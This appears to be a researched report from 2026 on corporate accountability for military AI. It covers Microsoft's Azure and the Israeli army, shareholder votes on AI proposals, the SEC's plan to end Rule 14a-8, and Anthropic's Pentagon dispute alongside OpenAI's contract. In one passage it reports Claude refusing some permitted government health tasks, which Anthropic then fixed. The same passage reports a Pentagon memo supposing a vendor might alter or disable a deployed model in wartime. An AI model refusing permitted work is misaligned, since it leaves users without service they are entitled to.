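Microsoft had already opened the reporting channel the previous autumn. Employees can use it to report misuse without going to a newspaper, though they may hesitate after seeing colleagues dismissed. No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). The shareholders objected that the new measures had no deadlines, and wanted to know whether Israel had used the recordings to choose targets. Their proposal on human rights due diligence had won more than 26% of the vote in 2025 and was due for another vote on 8 December 2026.

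Neither Microsoft nor Covington could answer that question, because they had never looked at the recordings. Microsoft has a good reason not to look. Hospitals, banks and human rights groups also keep files on Azure, and they would have reason to leave if the company read customers' data whenever someone made an accusation. But a supplier that cannot inspect how customers use its cloud will often depend on leaks to enforce its rules.

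By May 2026 the Israeli military's computing units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software, according to estimates in Globes. Both sides reportedly wanted to renew the contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year. In August 2026, a year after the encampment, organisers told KIRO 7 that they still wanted a complete break (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

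This substitution may have made matters worse for Palestinians, because the work moved from a company that had shown it would enforce a ban on mass surveillance to two companies that had agreed not to withhold service. Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reports that in November 2026 The Guardian published documents showing that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with face recognition. Amazon's critics now have the kind of evidence that led Microsoft to act, but Amazon's contract gives it much less freedom to respond.

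The surveillance might have continued even if all three companies had refused. Sariel turned to Microsoft because the army's own servers could not hold so many recordings, but one source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that buying more servers would have cost considerably less than using Azure. A joint refusal would probably have delayed the unit while it built its own storage, and the unit would also have lost the help of the engineers who were adapting the cloud to its needs.

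## How shareholders have voted on AI, 2019 to 2026

The investors who want Microsoft to check its military customers more closely cannot order it to do so, but they can put an advisory proposal to a shareholder vote. Shareholders have voted on such proposals about AI since 2019, when Amazon's investors considered the sale of face recognition to governments. None of the AI proposals in the two tables below won a majority, though two received more than 40% of the vote. At companies whose founders hold most of the votes, the published percentages understate support among other shareholders.

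### Requests about military, police and immigration customers

| Company and year | Request | Filer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2019 | Stop selling face recognition to governments unless an outside evaluation clears it | Activist investors | 2.42% |
| Amazon, 2019 | Commission an independent study of face recognition's risks to rights | Activist investors | 27.55% |
| Amazon, 2022 | Commission a similar study | Activist investors | 40.69% |
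| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on the risks of being known as a weapons developer | Activist investors | 15.26% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on how well its human rights due diligence detects and stops misuse by customers | 60 investors, including religious groups | 26.34% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with serious human rights problems, such as Saudi Arabia | An individual shareholder | 27.48% |
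| Palantir, 2026 | Publish an assessment of its products' effects on human rights | Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace | 13% |

Microsoft (2025) calculates support from the votes for and against, excluding abstentions, while the 2019 Amazon percentages count abstentions as votes against. The difference is usually small. For example, counting abstentions would lower support for Microsoft's due diligence proposal from 26.34% to 25.8%.

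Investors at other companies, like Amazon's in 2019, have been more willing to ask for information than to restrict whom a company sells to. In 2021 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a ban on selling face recognition to any government, but at the same meeting approved a request for a report on the company's sexual harassment policies. In 2022, however, they rejected two requests for reports related to government customers, one on government use of Microsoft's technology and the other on its products for the military.

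The 2024 weapons proposal was a mild request. According to PRI's *Report on Risks of Weapons Development*, it asked for an independent assessment of the "reputational and financial risks" to Microsoft, but not of harm to anyone else. Glass Lewis (2024) advised its clients to vote for it, against the board's recommendation, because more disclosure could help shareholders. It won 15.26% of the vote, up from the 10.52% that PRI's *Review risks for weapons development* records for an earlier version, which cited the Army headset. It may have failed because many investors regard a defence contract as ordinary, profitable business.

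The due diligence proposal did better, probably because its sponsors could point to a specific failure. They filed it in July 2025, questioning whether Microsoft could detect misuse. The revelations about Unit 8200's phone recordings a few weeks later largely confirmed their doubts, and Microsoft had cut off some of the unit's services by the vote that December.

Microsoft's board opposed the proposal. A month before the vote, the company's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) described to shareholders a new channel for employees' reports and extra steps in its due diligence. An undecided investor could reasonably conclude that management was already dealing with the problem, but one who had read about the first review, which found no evidence of harm, could just as reasonably want someone to test whether the new steps worked.

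Another objection was that the sponsors were singling out Israel. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, called the proposal "an anti-Israel campaign masquerading as human-rights oversight" and regretted that Norway's sovereign wealth fund and a major proxy adviser had backed the proposal. The sponsors' main example came from Gaza, but the report they requested would cover every customer. The proposal on Saudi Arabia and similar countries won slightly more support, which suggests that Israel did not decide most investors' votes. GeekWire reported that the two proposals did far better than any other outside proposal at the meeting.

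Shareholders were due to vote on the due diligence proposal again on 8 December 2026. The new text, published by the Catholic organisation IPJC (2026), adds concerns about Microsoft's cloud services for ICE and its partnership with Palantir. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supports the sponsors, says they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, almost four times as much as the previous year's group held. That is about 0.01% of the company, so the result depends on whether large funds support the proposal.

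### Requests about data, climate and jobs

Most AI proposals have been about how a company obtains its training data, how much energy its data centres use, or how AI will affect its workers and the public, not about armies or police forces.

| Company and year | Request | Filer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Investors working with Open MIC, a nonprofit | 21.20% |
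| Apple, 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO, the American union federation | 37.5% |
| Netflix, 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO | 43.3% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on how it obtains data for AI | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | 36.19% |
| Microsoft, 2024 and 2025 | Report on the risks of supplying AI for oil and gas production | Climate-minded investors | 9.71%, then 8.75% |
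| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on its oversight of data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 13.36% |
| Amazon, 2025 and 2026 | Report on how AI data centres affect its climate targets | Climate-minded investors | 20.1%, then 18.4% |
| Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | Report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.4%, then 12.3% |
| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | Report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 9.9%, then 10.2% |

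Shareholder support for AI proposals peaked in 2024. Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike the year before, partly over AI, and the AFL-CIO then took the issue to shareholders of Apple and several media companies. It asked the companies only to report how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. Apple tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, but SEC staff refused to support the exclusion. Apple's board then argued that the report could reveal strategic plans to competitors.

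At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026), a summary of research by the proxy adviser ISS, reports a similar decline across American companies, from 10.4% in the first half of 2025 to 7.8% in the first half of 2026.

Support for repeated proposals has been more stable than the falling averages suggest. Between 2025 and 2026, support for the data proposals at Alphabet and Meta barely changed, and support for Amazon's climate report fell by less than two percentage points. Less popular proposals helped lower the average. One to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI won 3.7%, and one asking Amazon to create an AI advisory council for workers won almost no support. Glass Lewis concluded that investors are reluctant to overrule a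 board unless the sponsor identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

The sharper fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain. At Microsoft, support for the National Legal and Policy Center's proposals about AI data fell by more than 20 percentage points in a year, although the two requests were similar. Mishra suggests that investors have backed fewer environmental and social proposals in general because some requests became too prescriptive, some investors feared a political backlash, and companies published more information. The last reason fits AI well. In early 2024 many companies had said little about how they used AI, so a request for a basic report addressed an obvious gap.

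The same group's results also show that investors do not vote strictly by political camp. The National Legal and Policy Center usually campaigns against corporate diversity and climate policies. Its *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024) urged Microsoft's shareholders to back the group's request about the sources of AI data, and more than a third of votes supported it. The group's *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025) cited copyright lawsuits, Microsoft's collection of customer data and its relationship with OpenAI, which might worry investors of any political opinion.

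Proposals with a more partisan purpose get much less support. Mishra found that proposals opposing companies' environmental and social policies averaged about 1.6% in 2026. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, a request for a report on censorship by generative AI won 0.69%.

### What the results look like without the founders

Dual-class shares limit how much support a proposal can win when the founders oppose it. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, the founders held 52.9% of the votes, so a proposal they opposed would have won 47.1% even if every other shareholder had backed it. At Meta, where the founder's side held 60.8%, the maximum was 39.2%.

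Dividing the published percentage by the share of votes that the founders do not control gives an estimate of support among the other shareholders. A 2026 proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.2% of the vote, and the founders did not control 47.1%. If all shares voted and the founders voted against the proposal, about 66% of the other votes (31.2 ÷ 47.1) supported it, and the founders' votes defeated it.

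Support among the outside shareholders who voted was probably a little higher. Founders nearly always vote, but some small investors do not, which raises the founders' share of the votes cast. If a tenth of the outside votes were missing, 31.2% support overall would mean that about 70% of the outside votes cast were in favour.

The calculation gives a different picture of the AI proposals:

| Proposal in 2026 | Published support | Estimated support outside the founders |
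|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights, Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Equal voting rights, Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Risks of misusing outside data for AI, Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Risks of misusing outside data for AI, Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| AI data centres and climate targets, Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| AI data centres and climate targets, Meta | 6.9% | 18% |

Amazon has no such share structure, and its climate proposal won 18.4%. Shareholder support for action on data centres looks similar at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta when the founders' votes are excluded, although the published figure for Amazon is more than twice as high as those for the other two. About a quarter of outside votes at Alphabet and Meta supported the data proposals, roughly the same as for human rights proposals at Microsoft. On AI, unlike on voting rights, the founders did not override a majority of outside votes at either company.

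Palantir's vote is the exception, at least by its sponsors' calculation. In June 2026 shareholders voted on whether the company should publish a human rights impact assessment, a study of how its products affect people's rights. One of Palantir's three classes of stock, Class F, exists to give Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen 49.999999% of the voting power. The proposal won 13% of the total vote, but Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026) calculated that 56% of non-insider votes supported it.

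If the proposal won 13% of all votes and 56% of the votes not cast by insiders, then outsiders cast about 23% of the votes and insiders about 77%. That is well above the 49.999999% associated with Class F. Insiders also hold shares in the other two classes, and many outside shareholders probably did not vote. The sponsors subtracted all the insiders' shares listed in Palantir's proxy statement and assumed that all those shares were voted against the proposal.

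The result depends heavily on that assumption. If some insider shares went unvoted and insiders cast only 70% of the votes, the same 13% would mean that 43% of non-insider votes were in favor. The estimate therefore shows that outside investors were far more supportive than the official result suggests, but it is weaker evidence that a majority of them voted in favor.

Some of the world's largest investors supported the proposal, including Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and CalPERS, California's public pension fund. When the sponsors published their estimate, it was still unclear how the biggest index-fund managers had voted. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode together own more than 22% of Palantir, and BlackRock and Vanguard had opposed nearly every shareholder proposal the year before. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, had recently ended its involvement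 in Palantir by selling its shares, which also removed a potential vote for the proposal.

Companies could settle such disputes by publishing results for each class of stock. Shareholders voted on seven proposals requesting this in 2026, and Mishra reports average support of 17.3%, compared with 28.4% for proposals to abolish unequal voting rights. Some investors may think they can calculate the results themselves, though Palantir's case shows that this can take a lot of guesswork.

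### What companies did after the votes

A board can respond quickly when it loses a vote. After Microsoft's shareholders approved the proposal for a harassment report in 2021, the board announced within two months that it was hiring a law firm to review the company's policies, and it later published the findings. None of the AI proposals in the tables passed, and companies responded to them more selectively.

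Microsoft's response to the 2023 vote on misinformation shows how hard it is to credit shareholders with a change. In May 2024 the company published its first annual report on responsible AI, which covered some of what the investors had requested. But Microsoft had promised the White House such reports before the vote. Open MIC pressed Microsoft for an annual report on how it was reducing the risks, and its allies had also filed proposals about generative AI at Meta and Alphabet. The National Legal and Policy Center also returned to Microsoft in 2025, after winning 36% of the vote the year before.

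Palantir refused to do the assessment. Its board had argued before the vote that the assessment would produce no "materially useful information", that media reports about its products contained inaccuracies, and that its customer contracts were confidential. Confidentiality does constrain a company that works for intelligence agencies and armies, because even a general description of a system could help the people the system is meant to find. But Palantir could describe how it reviews customers without naming them, and an independent assessment could correct false reports more convincingly than the company can. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace filed the proposal again in October 2026.

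Sponsors sometimes get more by withdrawing a proposal before a vote. In 2022 the same order of nuns asked Microsoft to explain whether its lobbying matched its principles on subjects such as AI and human rights. They withdrew the request after the company promised to disclose more, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). Microsoft avoided a public vote, and the investors got a commitment that even a majority vote could not have forced. The agreement changed what Microsoft disclosed about its lobbying but did not restrict what it sold or to whom.

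These bargains depend on the company fearing a bad result. Sponsors withdrew 54 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 132 a year earlier. The number fell mostly because there were fewer proposals, but Mishra thinks companies also became less willing to negotiate because they expected to win the votes easily.

### A narrower right to propose

Shareholders filed 275 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 482 in the same period of 2025 and 605 in that of 2024, by Mishra's count. Political hostility and several years of poor results had already discouraged sponsors. In November 2025 the SEC also stopped helping them in most disputes over whether a company could exclude a proposal from its proxy statement.

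The SEC's review of exclusions had mattered even when it sided with the company. In 2025 Amazon wanted to leave out twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on only five, and sponsors withdrew three more. No regulator ruled on the seven that Amazon kept off its ballot in 2026. A review might have upheld some of those exclusions, but shareholders could no longer get one without going to court.

A few months earlier, Microsoft had excluded a proposal for an independent board chair without a response from the SEC. It asked the SEC in August 2025 to back the exclusion, but the federal government shut down before staff replied, and Microsoft withdrew its request. In a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, the company said the sponsor had no verifiable record of submitting the proposal on time. The SEC had usually accepted that reason. Manifest's *Microsoft Shareholder Proposal No Action SEC* nevertheless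 criticised the company for breaking with established practice.

Most companies did not copy Amazon. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) reports that many allowed votes on proposals they expected to defeat. In at least one case a federal court ordered a company to include a proposal, and several other lawsuits ended in settlements. Suing is affordable for a large pension fund but usually not for an investor with $2,000 of stock.

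On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave state law and each company's governing documents to determine whether a shareholder can put a proposal on the ballot. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued mainly on legal grounds that Congress never authorised the agency to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that the states have traditionally governed companies' internal affairs. In his *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026), Atkins denied that the SEC was trying "to silence shareholders" and predicted that states competing to attract companies would develop their own rules.

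The SEC also objected on practical grounds, saying that the rule forced its staff to interpret state law, discouraged states from experimenting, and had become an unintended way to influence companies. AI proposals illustrate the last objection. The staff would have to decide whether a company's choice of military customers is a broad policy question or everyday management, and securities law gives them no special competence to do so.

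The proposal's second part affects investors who would try to continue without the rule. A shareholder may be able to raise a matter at the annual meeting even if the company leaves it off its ballot, but most investors do not attend and instead authorise management to vote on their behalf. Under the amended rule, management could use that authority to vote against a shareholder proposal missing from its ballot, unless an investor had ticked a box to prevent it. Atkins argued that the box would give investors a choice they do not have now. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, replied that leaving the box blank would count as consent.

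Investors also dispute the SEC's estimate of what the rule costs. The agency expects abolishing the rule to save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. According to McRitchie, a longtime shareholder advocate, the agency put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research by the economists Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% rise in a company's share price beyond what the market would predict. For a large company, a gain of that size would be worth far more than the cost.

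That research does not settle the question for AI, because it measures what happens when proposals on subjects such as voting rights and board structure pass, whereas AI proposals seek different things and lose. A better argument for AI proposals is that shareholders can use them to warn a company early, as they did with the Microsoft due diligence proposal a few weeks before the phone-call revelations. The ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, stresses the private discussions that the rule makes possible. A company has more reason to meet a small investor who can otherwise force a public vote.

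A 2025 Texas law is an example of what state rules might look like. It lets many listed companies incorporated there require a sponsor to have held at least $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. The sponsor must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Supporters say these rules stop people with tiny stakes from using a company's ballot for political campaigns. The rules would also stop most religious orders and individuals, who have filed many of the proposals about AI customers. Sponsors can argue that the much lower thresholds in Rule 14a-8 still apply, but they would lose that argument if the rule were abolished.

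Microsoft has promised to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It made the promise in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). The group had also filed proposals to protect the right at Procter & Gamble and Oracle. Its campaign shows that conservatives who file proposals also want to keep the shareholder proposal rule, even though a Republican-led SEC is trying to abolish it. Microsoft's promise is short-term, but it could keep the human rights investors' proposals on the company's ballot for another year.

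By 1 December 2026 the public comment period had closed, but the SEC had not taken its final vote. McRitchie thought the vote might come before most companies hold their 2027 meetings. He wanted Congress to press for hearings and, if necessary, write the right to file proposals into law. Such a law would also resolve Atkins' main objection, which is that Congress has not given the SEC authority.

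### Who can vote at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

None of the proposals in the tables asked a company to delay or stop training a model. Shareholders in frontier labs could raise that question most directly, but they have weak voting rights or none.

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, went public that June. Before the listing, Elon Musk owned less than half of the company but controlled more than three-quarters of the votes. If he kept that level of control, a proposal he opposed could win less than a quarter of the votes, a lower maximum than at Alphabet or Meta. SpaceX is also a Texas corporation, so it can adopt the state's higher thresholds if it qualifies.

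OpenAI remains private. After its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27%, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation, and employees and other investors held the rest. Only the foundation appoints the directors. Microsoft's shareholders can ask their own board about its relationship with OpenAI, as the National Legal and Policy Center did in 2025, and Microsoft could then use its influence as an investor and supplier. But even if such a proposal won a majority, Microsoft could not order OpenAI to change a model or refuse a customer.

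Anthropic was private throughout its dispute with the Pentagon in February and March 2026, so no outsider could use Rule 14a-8 to ask for a vote on the military uses it refused to allow. Its investors could press the chief executive in private or refuse to put in more money, and they had reasons to push in either direction. Anthropic could lose customers if it broke with the Pentagon, but giving in could damage its reputation and drive away researchers. Amazon and Google had especially conflicting interests because they had invested in Anthropic and also sold cloud services to the Pentagon, but their Anthropic stock normally carried no vote.

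## February to March 2026: Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepts a contract

In July 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to prototype AI tools for the Pentagon. The planned uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting" (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broke with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude and signed a new deal with OpenAI the same day. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had asked their companies to refuse. They did not prevent the deal, but OpenAI renegotiated part of it within three days.

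### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's military terms had always included two red lines, or prohibited uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that kill without human control. The company could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in Anthropic's later lawsuit.

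The Pentagon had not treated these terms as a danger, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. But when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in autumn 2025, officials asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" terms instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would now have contradicted a general policy.

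Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

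Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow the government to use a model this way.

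Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. This red line was therefore based mostly on an engineering judgement, and Anthropic could drop it once the technology improved.

### Why the Pentagon objected

Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers and would not give any of them a veto over its decisions. Microsoft had likewise argued in 2018 that companies should defer to elected government.

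The Pentagon also had a practical worry about relying on Anthropic during military operations. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. A commander in the middle of an attack cannot wait for that call to be answered. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the deadline that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials could still wonder whether the company would object to a later one.

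In a memo dated 2 March, Michael went further and argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence for this is weak. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before using it. Anthropic might more plausibly train a future version to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered part of the contract. Claude had already refused some government requests, but in the one case Lin described, health officials were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

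### Who decided at Anthropic

There is little sign that employees forced Amodei to refuse. The red lines were in Anthropic's military terms from the start, and he argued for limits on both uses in a January essay. Anthropic argued that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". No staff petition is known to have preceded the decision.

Amodei still had reason to think about his staff, because Anthropic attracts researchers who care about such limits. A chief executive who expects them to resign may turn down a contract before anyone threatens to leave, and outsiders would not see the pressure. On the day of the deadline, he wrote to employees that the company had held its red lines "with integrity". He plainly wanted their approval, but he might have made the same decision without it.

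OpenAI's leaders accepted the contract even though some of its researchers also wanted these limits and signed an open letter that week. Anthropic's staff may have been more united, but the simplest explanation for the difference is that the two companies' leaders disagreed about which terms were acceptable. Anthropic's refusal is therefore weak evidence of employee power, although it shows what employees can gain when a chief executive already agrees with them.

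### The designation and the lawsuits

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it affected only customers who used Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts. Even so, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the government enforced the full ban.

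On the morning the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described the company as an unacceptable security threat. Lin later cited the email as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that the law Hegseth had cited, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply to the company.

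The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The other law covers sabotage by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. The majority held that officials had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

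Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. As December began, Anthropic had won on the government-wide ban but lost on its exclusion from defence work.

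The Pentagon found other suppliers. By September it was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It had kept access to Claude during the transition, and Amodei had offered to support the model at nominal cost, so the refusal caused expense and trouble for the military but no known gap in service.

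The rest of the government did not shun Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying the company's new Mythos model, according to April news reports cited by Lin. But in September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

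### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees appeared before Hegseth's deadline expired. Its signers asked both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the uses that Anthropic had ruled out.

The signers were trying to stop the Pentagon from replacing a company that refused with one that would agree, as it had when Project Maven continued without Google. Hegseth had relied on that option when he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The signers hoped that executives would find it easier to refuse if they knew that employees at a rival company wanted their own executives to refuse too.

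The number of signatures grew quickly:

| When | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 |
| Soon afterwards | Almost 400 | More than 50 | More than 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| By 10 March | Not known | Not known | Nearly 900 |
| Highest reported count | Not known | Not known | Nearly 1,000 |

The earliest figures come from Axios, and the next come from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The count for 28 February comes from Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The highest total comes from TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

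On 28 February the signers made up about one in 350 of Alphabet's employees and at least one in 110 of OpenAI's. If the split between the companies stayed the same, a total of 1,000 signatures would mean about one in 230 at Alphabet and one in 70 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is probably too high, because Google's count had been growing faster. Both proportions are far below the one in 20 who signed Google's Maven letter. OpenAI's is also far below the 97% of its employees who threatened to leave in 2023, but they wanted their chief executive back, while the 2026 signers were opposing theirs.

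Employees could tell each other that they wanted their companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but only executives could commit to refusing. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon a day after the letter passed 200 signatures, and Google signed a classified contract that spring. Even if both had refused, the Pentagon could have turned to xAI, whose employees the letter did not address.

### The employees' court brief

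*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic hours after it sued. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American lab would damage the country's competitiveness in AI and discourage researchers from openly discussing the technology's risks.

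Lin cited a brief by 38 AI workers when she found that the government's actions would deter people from speaking. The brief probably did not decide the case, because the government did not dispute that point. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief in Washington, where the majority ruled for the Pentagon. A group called Values-Led Investors filed one there too, one of the few signs of shareholder involvement in the dispute.

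Still, the employees were helping a competitor resist a customer that their own companies wanted to supply. A brief also harms an employer less than a refusal would, because OpenAI's management itself opposed the designation.

### What OpenAI signed, and what it changed

OpenAI published parts of its new contract on 28 February, the day after signing it. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless claimed to have three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

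OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argued that the armed forces needed good AI to face adversaries who were adopting it. OpenAI wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs, and said it had asked officials to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic. It also argued that its safeguards were better than Anthropic's because the models would run only on cloud servers, where OpenAI could operate its own safety filters, and because OpenAI engineers with security clearances would be involved. This argument had force because Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was obeying its limits.

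Employees publicly questioned the deal, and some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and switched to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman approached Michael to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March he published a memo to staff announcing new clauses, and conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal's announcement and looked opportunistic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that both sides had agreed to the new language but not formally signed it.

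| Subject | Wording published on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes" | No published change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" existing law | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance", "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" that the ban covers it |
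| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion | OpenAI said that they would need a new agreement, but published no clause |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | No published change |

The clause on bought data was the most valuable addition because it covered the legal form of surveillance that Amodei had described. The original wording did little more than require the Pentagon to obey the law. Officials could sign that without giving anything up because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, the government considers some mass surveillance of Americans legal. OpenAI, however, said that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to do it.

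Lawyers disagreed about how much the new clauses would restrain the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought they significantly improved the terms on surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, agreed that they were better but said the government could "drive a truck through the 'intentionally' language". American surveillance law already forbids the NSA to target Americans intentionally when it collects foreign communications, but the agency still gathers many of their messages as a by-product and has been allowed to search them. The Pentagon could likewise argue that it was not intentionally watching Americans.

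Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, found other gaps. The new clause bans "tracking" and "monitoring", which might mean only surveillance that continues over time, so a single request for the names of everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip might be allowed. He also thought it odd that the contract recorded what the Pentagon "understands" instead of prohibiting the practice.

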